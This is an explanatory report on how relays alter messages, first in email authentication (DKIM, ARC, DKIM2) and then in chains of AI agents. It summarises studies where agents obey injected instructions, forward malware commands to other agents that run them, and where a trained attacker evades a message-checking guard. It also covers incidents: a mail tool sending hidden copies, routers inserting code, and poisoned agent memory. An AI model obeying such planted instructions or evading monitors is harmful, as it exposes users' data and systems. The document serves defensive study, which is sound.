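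The choir's list puts "[Choir]" at the start of the subject of Anna's message and adds a footer explaining how to unsubscribe. After these small changes, the fingerprint no longer matches, so her provider's signature fails. It would fail in the same way if somebody had changed Tuesday to Wednesday, so the receiving server cannot tell from the failure whether the change was harmless or fraudulent.

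The failure matters because of two related standards. SPF lets a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DMARC lets it ask recipients to reject any message in its name that passes neither SPF nor DKIM. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, explain how forwarding makes both checks fail. The choir's server is not on the list that Anna's provider published, so SPF fails, and the footer has broken the DKIM signature. If her provider has asked recipients to reject such messages, some members of the choir will never see hers. The provider can't fix this by adding every possible forwarder to its SPF list, because there are too many and they keep changing.

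Some lists avoid the problem by putting their own address in the From line. The message then passes, but members no longer see Anna's address as the sender and have no verified link to her.

### ARC and the forwarder's word

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (RFC 8617, IETF, 2019) describes a different, experimental remedy. Under ARC, the choir's server checks Anna's message before changing it and records the result, such as whether her provider's DKIM signature was valid. It then changes the message and signs both the result and the new version. If another server forwards the message, it adds its own result and signature, and the final recipient can check the whole chain.

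The chain shows which of the participating servers handled the message and what each reported. It also shows that somebody changed the message, but not how. Anna's original wording may be gone, so the recipient can't recheck her signature and has to rely on the choir server's report. A dishonest server could invent a message from Anna, record that her signature had been valid, and add its own valid signature to that record. India's central bank similarly had to rely on Punjab National Bank's assurance that every Swift message had a ledger entry.

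With ARC, recipients therefore had to decide which forwarders to believe, rather than whether Anna's provider had signed the text. Adams and Levine report that it worked well inside single organisations, whose servers already trusted one another. On the open internet, recipients would have needed a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, and nobody built one in ten years of trying. Early adopters kept lists of approved forwarders instead. Recipients also had to decide how many hops to accept and what to do when verdicts conflicted. Approved forwarders became good targets for attackers, who could break into one, imitate one or look for one with lax standards.

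Adams and Levine propose that the IETF end the ARC experiment and reclassify the protocol as "Historic", which would discourage new use without banning it. They published their first version in April 2026 and a revised one in October. Mail providers may take longer to stop using ARC. *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026), by the mail-services firm CaptainDNS, reported in June that Gmail and Apple's iCloud still relied on it for some forwarded or bulk mail.

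### DKIM2 and changes that a recipient can undo

The proposed successor to DKIM keeps the chain of signatures but adds a record of what each relay changed. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, call the record a recipe, because the recipient can follow it to rebuild the earlier version. With Anna's message it would work like this:

1. Her provider fingerprints the text and the header lines. It signs the fingerprints together with the time and the addresses used for delivery.
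2. The choir's server checks this signature, then adds its footer and subject tag.
3. It fingerprints the new version and attaches a recipe, which amounts to "keep lines 1 and 2 of the text, and change the subject back to *Rehearsal*".
4. It signs the new record, and its signature also covers the earlier records and signatures.
5. The recipient's server checks the message as it arrived. It then follows the recipe and compares the rebuilt message with the fingerprints that Anna's provider signed.

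If several relays have edited a message, the recipient undoes their changes one at a time, starting with the latest.

The choir's server cannot pass off a false version of what Anna wrote. If its recipe rebuilt the text with "Wednesday", the result would not match her provider's fingerprint. The server could remove the earlier records and start a new chain, but DKIM2 requires the From address to match the domain that signs for it. The server could then sign only for a message from its own domain, not one from Anna's address.

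DKIM2 also deals with replay. A DKIM signature does not cover the addresses used for delivery, so a spammer can get a reputable provider to sign one message and then send a million copies. Under DKIM2, the recipient of each leg has to match the sender of the next. A spammer who resends the message has to sign as an intermediary, which identifies the spammer's domain. Providers with many mailboxes can also count the copies. A genuine mailing list sets a flag to show that it is sending to many people. Signatures expire after 14 days.

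The table compares the three systems.

| What a relay does to Anna's message | DKIM | ARC | DKIM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a footer and signs for it | Her provider's signature fails | The chain is valid, and the relay vouches for the original | Passes, and the recipient can remove the footer and check her text |
| Changes Tuesday to Wednesday and records nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Changes Tuesday to Wednesday and signs for it | Fails | The chain is valid, and the change is invisible | Passes, with "Tuesday" in the recipe |
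| Deletes an attachment and keeps no copy | Fails | The chain is valid, and the relay vouches for the original | The recipient cannot verify the original |

The third row shows the most important limit. Clayton and colleagues state that a pass means nobody made undeclared changes, but that it does not show whether the declared changes are harmless. A recipient who sees "Wednesday" is still misled unless they or their mail program checks the recipe. But the message contains evidence of which domain made the change, so providers can treat that domain's mail with more suspicion in future. The telegraph customers in the Primrose case, by contrast, depended on the company having kept its office copies.

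A recipe has to contain any text that the relay removed, so a security gateway that deleted a virus would have to send the virus along with the message. DKIM2 lets the gateway declare instead that nobody can rebuild the earlier text. The message then fails full verification, and the recipient has to decide whether to accept it. The recipient might do so because it has a contract with the gateway, but forwarding the message further may well fail. Relays do not have this option for header lines and must record every change that the signatures cover.

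Recipes also suit small edits better than large ones. Relays were expected to use the method mainly to remove added text, according to an earlier draft in Potaroo's *Domain Keys Identified Mail (dkim) Internet Drafts*. An AI agent that summarises a document replaces nearly every line, so its recipe would have to contain most of the original.

DKIM2 does not let Anna specify which edits she would accept. Earlier versions had a "donotmodify" flag, but Clayton and colleagues removed it during 2026. A recipient can therefore see every change the relays report, but still has to judge which ones Anna would have allowed.

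### DKIM2 at the end of 2026

DKIM2 is not yet a standard. The IETF (2026) asked its DKIM working group whether to adopt the draft, with a deadline of 16 March 2026, and the group adopted it. The latest version, from 1 November, is intended to become a standard but has not yet gone to the IESG, the steering group that approves IETF standards. According to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* (2026), the working group had planned to submit all its documents by the end of 2025. Its charter allows it to publish the mechanism as an experiment first, as the IETF did with ARC.

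DKIM2's design is still changing. The November version added a way for a domain to stop its subdomains from signing in its name, which matters to hosting companies that give subdomains to customers. Deployment has barely begun, and PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026) reported in August that the major mailbox providers did not yet support DKIM2.

In *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface*, Moccia (2026) suggests an easier start, using the plug-in interface that many mail servers already have. The proposal, one engineer's draft, makes the chain of custody and the defence against replay compulsory but leaves the recipes for message text optional. That would bring some of the benefits sooner. But a provider that adopted only the compulsory part could trace the servers that handled Anna's message but couldn't remove the choir's footer to check what she wrote.

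## What happens in experiments when one agent in a chain alters a message?

A language model that translates, summarises or reorganises a document usually writes out the whole text again, unlike a mailing list that adds a footer, and it can change something each time. Researchers have measured how much information chains of models lose when nobody interferes, and how much damage an attacker can do through one agent or one link. Knowing the ordinary losses helps in detecting attacks, because a changed figure is suspicious only if figures normally pass through the chain unchanged.

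### Chains with no attacker

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 steps, with a language model at each step working from the previous step's output. Each chain used one of six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran every combination of model and instruction five times on each of 20 starting texts, for 100 chains per combination.

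The team measured rudeness, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Rude language disappeared almost at once, so a furious complaint might reach the person handling it as a polite one. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

Perez and colleagues estimated where a text would settle by fitting a straight line, final value = *a* + *s* × starting value. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly moves every text towards *a* / (1 − *s*). Suppose, for illustration, that a text's final length is 300 characters plus 0.4 times its starting length. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after two, while one of 200 characters grows to 380 and then 452, so both approach 500. The pull towards a settling point was strongest when the instructions left the model the most freedom, and weakest for rephrasing.

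Results after one step were a poor predictor of results after many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic writing than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's writing was much less toxic. None of these measures shows whether the models preserved the facts.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts survived repeated translation. Small models translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times over. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each result into individual claims and compared them with the original.

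In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After a hundred, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a large rock. Each version gives a specific sum and accident, so someone who saw only the last one would have little reason to doubt it.

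Llama 3.1 lost facts from news articles about four and a half times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. In the hardest set-up, each round passed through four languages, with either Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the factual score had fallen to 0.054 out of 1. Ninety more rounds reduced it only to 0.04, because few facts remained.

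Tighter instructions slowed the loss, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With the temperature close to zero, texts translated through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stabilized. The figures are a poor estimate of losses in a working pipeline, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters and few real documents are translated through Thai a hundred times.

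### Twenty edits to an office document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested larger models on something closer to office work. They collected real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystallography files, and wrote pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For instance:

1. A model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense.
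2. In a new session, the model merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.2 kg for 200 g.
4. The model starts on another pair of edits, using the ledger it has just rebuilt.

After ten pairs of edits (20 in total), the 19 models had lost half of the content on average, and the best three had lost about a quarter. The table shows the average share of content that survived and how many runs included at least one severe failure, meaning a pair of edits that lost ten points or more.

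| Model | Kept after 2 edits | Kept after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

A test of only two edits would have misled a buyer choosing between GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, which looked equally good at that point but finished almost 16 points apart. Compounding the early loss also predicts the final score poorly. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3 per cent of what remained in every pair of edits, it would have ended with 56 per cent, but it ended with 71.5 per cent.

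The losses were also uneven, with severe failures accounting for about 80 per cent of the damage and many other edits leaving the document almost perfect. A ledger could therefore come through fifteen edits intact and lose a tenth of its content in the next, and a user would see the same thing if somebody had tampered with it at that point. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly left entries in place but got them wrong, which is harder to notice.

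The models did worse under conditions that are common in agent pipelines. GPT 5.4 kept 91.4 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9 per cent of those ten times as long. Removing unrelated files from its input raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8 per cent. Giving four GPT models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their scores by six points on average, although better-designed tools might have helped. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 per cent.

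Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. The test is harsher than most office work, where people seldom undo an edit and somebody may check the results between steps. But the users who most want to delegate often lack the time or expertise to check.

### Four ways to tamper

Experiments with deliberate tampering differ mainly in what the attacker controls. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the agent-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker rewrites the messages that reach one agent. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the attacker spread smaller changes over several rounds of conversation. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), one agent passed another a harmful command that the researchers had planted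 in a document. The faulty agents in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) simply made mistakes, which the other agents might or might not catch.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Models in the agents | Tasks | Layouts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Messages reaching one agent | Mostly GPT-4o | Science questions, programming | Chain, tree, all-to-all, random | No other attack |
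| Yan and colleagues | Some of the links, over several rounds | Llama 3.1 70B; also GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Research, programming, science and maths questions | Chain, all-to-all, hierarchy | Four earlier attacks |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | One document | 18 models available in July 2025 | Answering questions from documents | Two agents in a row | The same models, attacked without a second agent |
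| Huang and colleagues | One agent's role description, or its messages | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Programming, arithmetic, translation, judging answers | Chain, all-to-all, hierarchy | The same systems without added errors |

### Rewriting what one agent reads

In the agent-in-the-middle experiments, the attacker knew what task the agents were doing but not which models they used or how they were connected. A separate language model read each message on its way to the chosen agent and wrote misleading instructions for that agent. The attacker aimed either to make the whole system refuse to help or to make it produce a particular wrong output. The wrong output was either an answer letter moved four places along the alphabet, so that B became F, or a program with an added function that listed the names of the user's files.

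The attacker succeeded in more than 40 per cent of attempts in all 64 combinations of aim, task, layout and software, and in most of them the figure was above 70 per cent. In a chain of three agents built with AutoGen, a common toolkit for such systems, the attacker made the system answer with the wrong letter in 93.1 per cent of biology questions and include the extra function in 95.2 per cent of one set of programming problems.

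He and colleagues did not report how often these outputs appear without an attack, but this hardly matters, because an agent would almost never answer F to a question with options A to D. A bigger gap is that they did not compare their attack with another one, since a much cruder message might have worked nearly as well. The results also depended heavily on wording. On biology questions in the all-to-all layout, the success rate was 13.6 per cent with the least persuasive of three versions and 43.9 per cent with the most persuasive. The researchers used the most persuasive version everywhere else.

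They also attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT the attacks succeeded at least 75.7 per cent of the time, whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev they succeeded between 45 and 70 per cent of the time against the programmer and the chief technology officer, but never against the chief executive or the chief product officer. The researchers attribute this to ChatDev fixing the goal and expected output of every phase, which leaves less room for a foreign instruction. This is plausible, because attacks through MetaGPT's product manager, which doesn't write code either, succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time.

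The study assumes that the attacker already has access to the messages. Yan and colleagues point out that the agents in most current toolkits run inside one program and pass messages by calling each other's functions, so there may be no network link to intercept. The risk is greater when agents run on different companies' machines.

### Smaller changes over several rounds

An agent that suddenly tells other agents to refuse a harmless question is easy to spot. Yan and colleagues therefore added a guard to their experiments, a language model that checked every message for signs of tampering. They trained an attacking model, MAST, to plan a series of changes that each stayed close to the original message in meaning and style, and to leave messages unchanged in some rounds.

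MAST succeeded in 71.8 to 95.3 per cent of attempts, depending on the task and layout, and had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 comparisons with earlier attacks. It scored 67.5 to 82.6 out of 100 for avoiding the guard, compared with 12.1 to 48.5 for the two versions of the agent-in-the-middle attack. Without the training, its success rate was only 32 to 36 per cent.

The comparison favors MAST in two ways. First, MAST chose its own goal for each task and counted as successful if that goal appeared in the final output, while the agent-in-the-middle attacks had to achieve a goal set by someone else. A thief who needs a payment to go to a particular account can't choose a different goal for each task. Second, one of the four methods compared with MAST was the error-injection method from the faulty-agent study, which was designed to damage work in general. The results are stronger evidence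 that a guard reading messages one at a time can miss a gradual attack than that an attacker can get any result they want.

### Why might a request from another agent succeed?

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether a model would run a command that installed malware on a test computer. They delivered it by three routes:

- The user typed the command. Of the 18 models, 17 ran it.
- The command was hidden in a document that the agent consulted to answer an ordinary question. Here 15 ran it.
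- One agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, whose job was to run commands. All 18 ran it.

In the last two cases the user also received a correct answer, with no sign that anything else had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all ran the hidden command when another agent passed it on, although they had resisted it when working alone.

These figures count a model as vulnerable if it ran the command even once in up to 18 attempts with six different wordings. A model that ran the command only 10 per cent of the time would have about an 85 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^18) of being counted as vulnerable after 18 independent attempts. This rule alone does not explain the gap between the routes, since the best single wording worked on 14 of the 18 models through a document and on all 18 through a second agent.

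Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. This could have several causes. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly in conversations with people, so a terse technical message from another program may look unlike anything the model has learned to refuse. The second agent's developer had also told it to carry out the instructions it received. Finally, the hidden text in the document put heavy pressure on the reader to act at once, which is a warning sign, but the first agent forwarded only the command.

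The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot show which one mattered. A cleaner test would send the same bare command to the same second agent twice, labelled once as from a user and once as from another agent.

A follow-up test suggests that the second agent's job and tools matter at least as much as the sender. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only check whether another computer was responding. The command still got through when it came from the user or a document, but never when it passed through a second agent, which kept only the address it needed. When the researchers switched to a more flexible file-search tool, the attack through a second agent worked again on all three models.

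### One faulty agent

Huang and colleagues measured how much worse a group of agents performed when one was unreliable. They either rewrote an agent's role description so that the agent would introduce errors, or altered its messages directly, by default changing a fifth of the lines in every message. They reported the drop in a score out of 100 rather than an attack success rate, because the errors had no particular aim.

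Scores fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic, by 9.9. Scores for judging answers and translating fell by only about five points each, perhaps because a slightly worse translation is still usable, whereas one wrong line can stop a program from working. In a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, the share of programming problems solved fell from 76.2 per cent to 43.3 per cent with a rewritten coder and to 40.9 per cent with altered messages. The tester, last in the chain, still let many of the errors through.

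Agents were better at catching syntax errors than code that ran but did the wrong thing. They also gave too much weight to reassuring words. In one example, all six systems accepted a buggy program once someone had added a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

Some groups did better with the errors than without them. A debating system based on GPT-3.5 improved by 12.1 per cent at judging answers. An obvious mistake made the other agents ask for a correction, and the corrected version sometimes fixed an older mistake too. In three of the systems, raising the share of bad lines in a message from 40 to 60 per cent improved the results, because the other agents then noticed the errors. A saboteur therefore does best with a few plausible errors, as MAST's designers also assumed.

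The group's programming score depended on which agent was faulty. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. The product manager decides what the other agents should build, and they have no independent account of what the customer wanted.

### Are chains weaker than other layouts?

He et al. and Huang et al. both conclude that chains are the most vulnerable layout, though the evidence is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. There is good reason to expect chains to be the most vulnerable, because the last agent sees only what the one before it sent, so nobody can compare the altered message with an untouched copy. In an all-to-all discussion, the other agents still have their own versions.

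| Experiment | How the chain compared |
|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-middle attack, in He and colleagues | Highest success rate in 12 of 16 comparisons; all-to-all was highest in the other 4 |
| Four earlier attacks, repeated by Yan and colleagues | Highest in 19 of 24 |
| MAST, in Yan and colleagues | Highest in 1 of 6; the hierarchy was highest in 5 |
| Faulty agents, in Huang and colleagues | Average drop of 23.7 points, against 10.5 for all-to-all and 5.5 for the hierarchy |

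Part of the chain's weakness may come from where the attacker stood. In the agent-in-the-middle study, the target was normally the second of three agents. In the chain, its message went straight to the agent that wrote the final answer. In the all-to-all layout, a third agent still had its say before a judge decided. On biology questions in AutoGen, the success rates were 93.1 per cent for the chain and 43.9 per cent for all-to-all. But when the researchers moved the attack to the third agent in the all-to-all layout, it succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time, slightly more than in the chain. In the tree, moving from a junior agent to a senior one raised the rate from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent. (The corresponding results for Camel, the other toolkit, are less reliable, because the paper's tables give the tree and all-to-all figures the other way round from each other.)

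The faulty-agent study has a different problem. It used two existing systems to represent each layout, and the systems differed in their instructions, number of agents and decision method as well as their layout. One of the two chains and one of the two all-to-all systems did only programming, the task that errors damaged most, while both hierarchies did all four tasks. The paper's conclusion also gives larger drops for the hierarchy than its abstract does (12.1 and 9.2 points for the two kinds of error), but still ranks the hierarchy as the most resilient.

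MAST could choose a different target in each round, which may be why it did best against hierarchies. A hierarchy protects the group from a bad junior agent because a senior agent compares several answers. But it also gives the senior agent more influence, so an attacker who can reach that agent's messages gains more. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the results for the tree.

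A chain is usually the weakest layout when the attacker is limited to one point in the middle. An attacker who can reach whoever sets the task or writes the final answer does well in any layout. The chains in these comparisons had only three to five agents, so they provide little evidence about whether longer ones are worse.

### Do better models help?

All the models in these four attack studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the attack success rates describe older systems. The studies still give some idea of which problems lessen as models improve.

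Accidental damage falls as models improve. In the document-editing test, GPT-4o kept 14.7 per cent of the content, and GPT 5.4, a model from 16 months later, kept 71.5 per cent. MAST also succeeded slightly less often against better agents, with a success rate of 72 to 94 per cent against Llama 3.1 and 63 to 86 per cent against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the sabotage comes from inside, a better model can do more damage because it is also better at following bad instructions. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's role description, the average damage rose from 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 to 18.2 with GPT-4o. When they altered the messages directly, so that the agent's own skill at sabotage played no part, the damage fell slightly, from 12.1 points to 11.3. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) followed this up with chains built from different sizes of two open-source model families.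 It describes a "compliance-correction symmetry", in which larger models are more useful to a saboteur and also better at repairing the damage.

Whether a newer pipeline is safer may then depend on which agent the attacker reaches and what the later agents can see. A capable agent at the end of the chain can spot a program that doesn't work or a total that doesn't add up. It is much less likely to notice an omission, such as the missing "refundable" in the hotel booking.

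## Have intermediaries altered messages in deployed agent systems?

Intermediaries have altered messages in working agent systems, but the ones caught so far were tools and services that agents used, not other agents. In September 2025, a tool for sending e-mail began copying its users' messages to an outside address. A study published in April 2026 tested 428 services that pass requests on to language models and found nine that inserted malicious code into the models' replies. Most of the remaining evidence comes from security researchers who attacked real products, which shows that the weaknesses exist but not that criminals have used them.

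### A mail tool that sent hidden copies

The mail tool, postmark-mcp, was an MCP server, a program that gives an AI agent an extra ability through the Model Context Protocol. Programmers installed it from npm, a public library of software packages. An agent wrote an e-mail and gave it to the tool, which passed it to Postmark, a commercial mail service, to send.

Koi, the security company that exposed the tool, says the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on every message. The intended recipients received exactly what the agent had written, and the tool appeared to work, so neither the recipients nor the agent had reason to complain. As in the Blanc brothers' telegraph fraud, a digital signature on the text would have passed verification.

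The relay was the tool, and its own maintainer seems to have misused it. Koi describes him as a software engineer from Paris who worked under his real name. He was an insider to the tool's users, but Postmark says that he had no connection with the company and that the package impersonated it. A thief could have taken over his account, but the hidden copies went to a domain that looked like another of his side projects. When Koi asked him for an explanation, he did not reply and deleted the package from npm.

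Koi's automated scanner had flagged version 1.0.16 fairly soon after its release because it behaved differently from earlier versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the version to 17 September 2025, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, appeared on 26 September.

The number of people who had mail copied is much less clear. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed each of those was an organisation sending 10 to 50 e-mails a day. That gave 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied e-mails a day. But ThaiCERT puts the total at a little over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, so downloads can hardly have held steady at 1,500 a week. Download counts also include repeat installs and automated systems that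 never send mail. Koi's estimate is probably too high, and neither Koi nor Postmark names an organisation whose mail was copied.

Deleting the package stopped new installations, but copies already on people's computers would have kept sending mail to the hidden address. Postmark, whose own service was unaffected, told users to remove the tool, check their mail logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by e-mail. Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident, so someone else could use the name.

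Attackers have also planted instructions in the software that agents run on. Zenity Labs traces a July 2025 prompt injection in Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, to a rogue change to code on GitHub. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a later Koi report of 341 malicious "skills", add-ons that teach an agent particular tasks. That figure counts packages rather than victims. Someone who writes a malicious skill is also a dishonest sender rather than a relay that changes somebody else's message.

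### Nine routers that inserted code

Many programmers reach language models through a router, a service that offers models from several companies at a single address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes what happens to a request:

1. The programmer's agent sends it to the router, using a password that the router issued.
2. The router picks one of its own accounts with a model provider and forwards the request.
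3. The model replies, often with a tool call, which tells the agent to run a command or edit a file, for instance.
4. The router passes the reply back, and the agent carries out the tool call.

HTTPS protection ends at the router, so the agent cannot tell whether the reply it receives is the one the model sent. If the router changes a command, a coding agent runs the changed version on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that no major provider signs its tool calls, and that none of the four agent frameworks tested, including Claude Code and Codex, checked whether replies had changed.

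Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often routers take advantage of this. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They planted bait, including credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

| What the router did | Number of routers |
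|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers that helped it avoid detection | 2 |
| Touched the planted AWS credentials | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 1 |

These groups may overlap, so between 17 and 29 routers misbehaved, or 4 to 7 per cent of the sample. Only the nine in the first row definitely altered messages. Those that took the bait misused what they read, which doesn't require altering the message.

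One of the 28 paid routers (3.6 per cent) inserted code, compared with 2 per cent of the free ones. This difference is not evidence that paid routers are worse, because one case in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 per cent.

Nine is also a minimum, because some routers tamper only under certain conditions and can pass a short test. But the researchers sampled marketplace sellers and free services, so the rates may not apply to the gateways that large companies buy or run themselves. They also counted routers rather than users, so the nine might have had thousands of customers or almost none.

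The emptied wallet belonged to the researchers, who had put it there to see whether anyone would steal from it, so it would also be wrong to count the theft as a loss to a user. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes the result as "real cryptocurrency theft", and the router did take real currency.

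The operators of the nine routers look like insiders. Like the group that ran malicious Tor exits in 2020, they could offer a relay and wait for people to use it. But a router may get its access from someone else, so someone further along the chain could be tampering without the operator's knowledge.

An honest router could expose all its customers if it relied on a stolen key or a badly secured service. Liu and colleagues tested this possibility with two more kinds of bait. They leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used 100 million tokens on it. They also set up decoys with weak security, which attracted 2 billion tokens of traffic. That traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that let it act without asking for approval.

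Outsiders can also compromise a router through its software. Traefik, which sells competing gateway products, describes an attack on LiteLLM, a program that many organisations use to run their own routers. The attack came through publicly distributed Python packages, and an organisation that installed the malicious version would have had malicious code inside a relay it believed it controlled.

The router counts don't show whether agents act on altered replies. A coding agent might run a planted command, or it might hit an error, try something else and never reach the command. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines whether tampering changes what coding agents do on realistic programming tasks. Researchers have also begun to study less visible kinds of cheating. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), published in November, covers the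 answers, tool permissions and billed usage that customers get from relays. It cites an industry survey of 171 services that looked for model substitution, in which a reseller charges for one model but supplies complete, plausible replies from another.

### From one agent to every agent in the account

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a platform on which companies run AI agents in AWS. On 8 October 2026 the security firm Zenity published an attack on it called AgentCorruption. According to *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers built a simple agent and persuaded it, in an ordinary chat, to hand over the temporary AWS credentials the platform had issued to it.

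Those credentials should have been of little use beyond that one agent, but the permissions that AgentCore attached by default covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could download other agents' source code, read private conversations, call internal agents not meant for the public, and collect stored passwords for connected services. Cornelißen points out that only the first step was new, because cloud engineers have known about over-broad permissions for years.

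The researchers also added entries to other agents' long-term memory that made those agents fetch instructions from an outside address before every answer. An agent's memory is a message to itself, written in one conversation and read in another, and an attacker who can edit the memory store can change the message in between. The stolen credentials would expire within hours, but the added entries would remain, and users would still think they were talking to their company's own agent.

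The relay here was an agent that outsiders had taken over, and Zenity found the weakness by testing. AWS fixed much of it, though slowly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can reveal its credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the over-broad default permissions |
| 14 February | AWS makes the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents |
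| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity finds the default permissions unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds that an agent can no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or open AWS's password store |

AWS also narrowed some other permissions, but Cornelißen's list of removed permissions does not include writing to another agent's memory. AWS denies that any of this is a vulnerability and calls it "expected and documented behavior". It has a point, since a customer who had set narrow permissions would have limited the damage to one agent. But people who follow a quick-start guide tend to get the defaults, and AWS did eventually tighten them.

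Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described similarly broad permissions in AgentCore's starter toolkit and called the result "Agent God Mode". SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates that report to 8 April 2026 and reports no patches in response. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, AWS's documentation now says the automatically created permissions are meant for development and testing.

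Zenity Labs' earlier *Inside the Agent Stack* demonstrated an attack closer to the postmark-mcp case. The researchers connected a malicious MCP server to AgentCore, with a tool whose description led agents to call it at the end of every conversation. The agent gave the tool the user's request and its own answer, and the tool sent both to the attacker's storage. In one scenario the victim was a finance chief's personal assistant. Unlike postmark-mcp, which copied messages itself, this attack tricked the agent into supplying them.

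An attacker can also forge the user's side of the conversation. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold showed that another browser extension could imitate a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the tasks could read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar. Claude did not check whether the click was real. The attacker could request only those nine tasks, but a user who had switched on "Act without asking" would not have seen the request.

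### Agents that pass on an attacker's instructions

In these demonstrations, the attacker interacted with each agent directly or used stolen credentials. In two others, one agent gave orders to another, as in an agent pipeline.

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for support tickets and other internal work, and its AI agents can find and call on one another. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed how a user with few privileges could exploit this by planting text in a record. When a colleague with more privileges asked an agent to deal with that record, the agent treated the text as an instruction and called on a more powerful agent to carry it out. The second agent became a confused deputy that could copy or change records using the colleague's privileges.

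The relay was an ordinary agent misled by text from an outsider who had a legitimate account on the system. AppOmni found the weakness by testing. ServiceNow replied that the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. Customers therefore have to restrict which agents can find each other, or require a person to approve the agents' actions.

In October 2026, the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin described a more general version, which he calls "protocol pivoting". Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, explains how an injected instruction enters one component and travels on as a normal work request. It might arrive over one protocol, such as the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), and end at a tool connected through MCP. The receiving agent may check the request less carefully than one from outside because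 it comes from a trusted agent.

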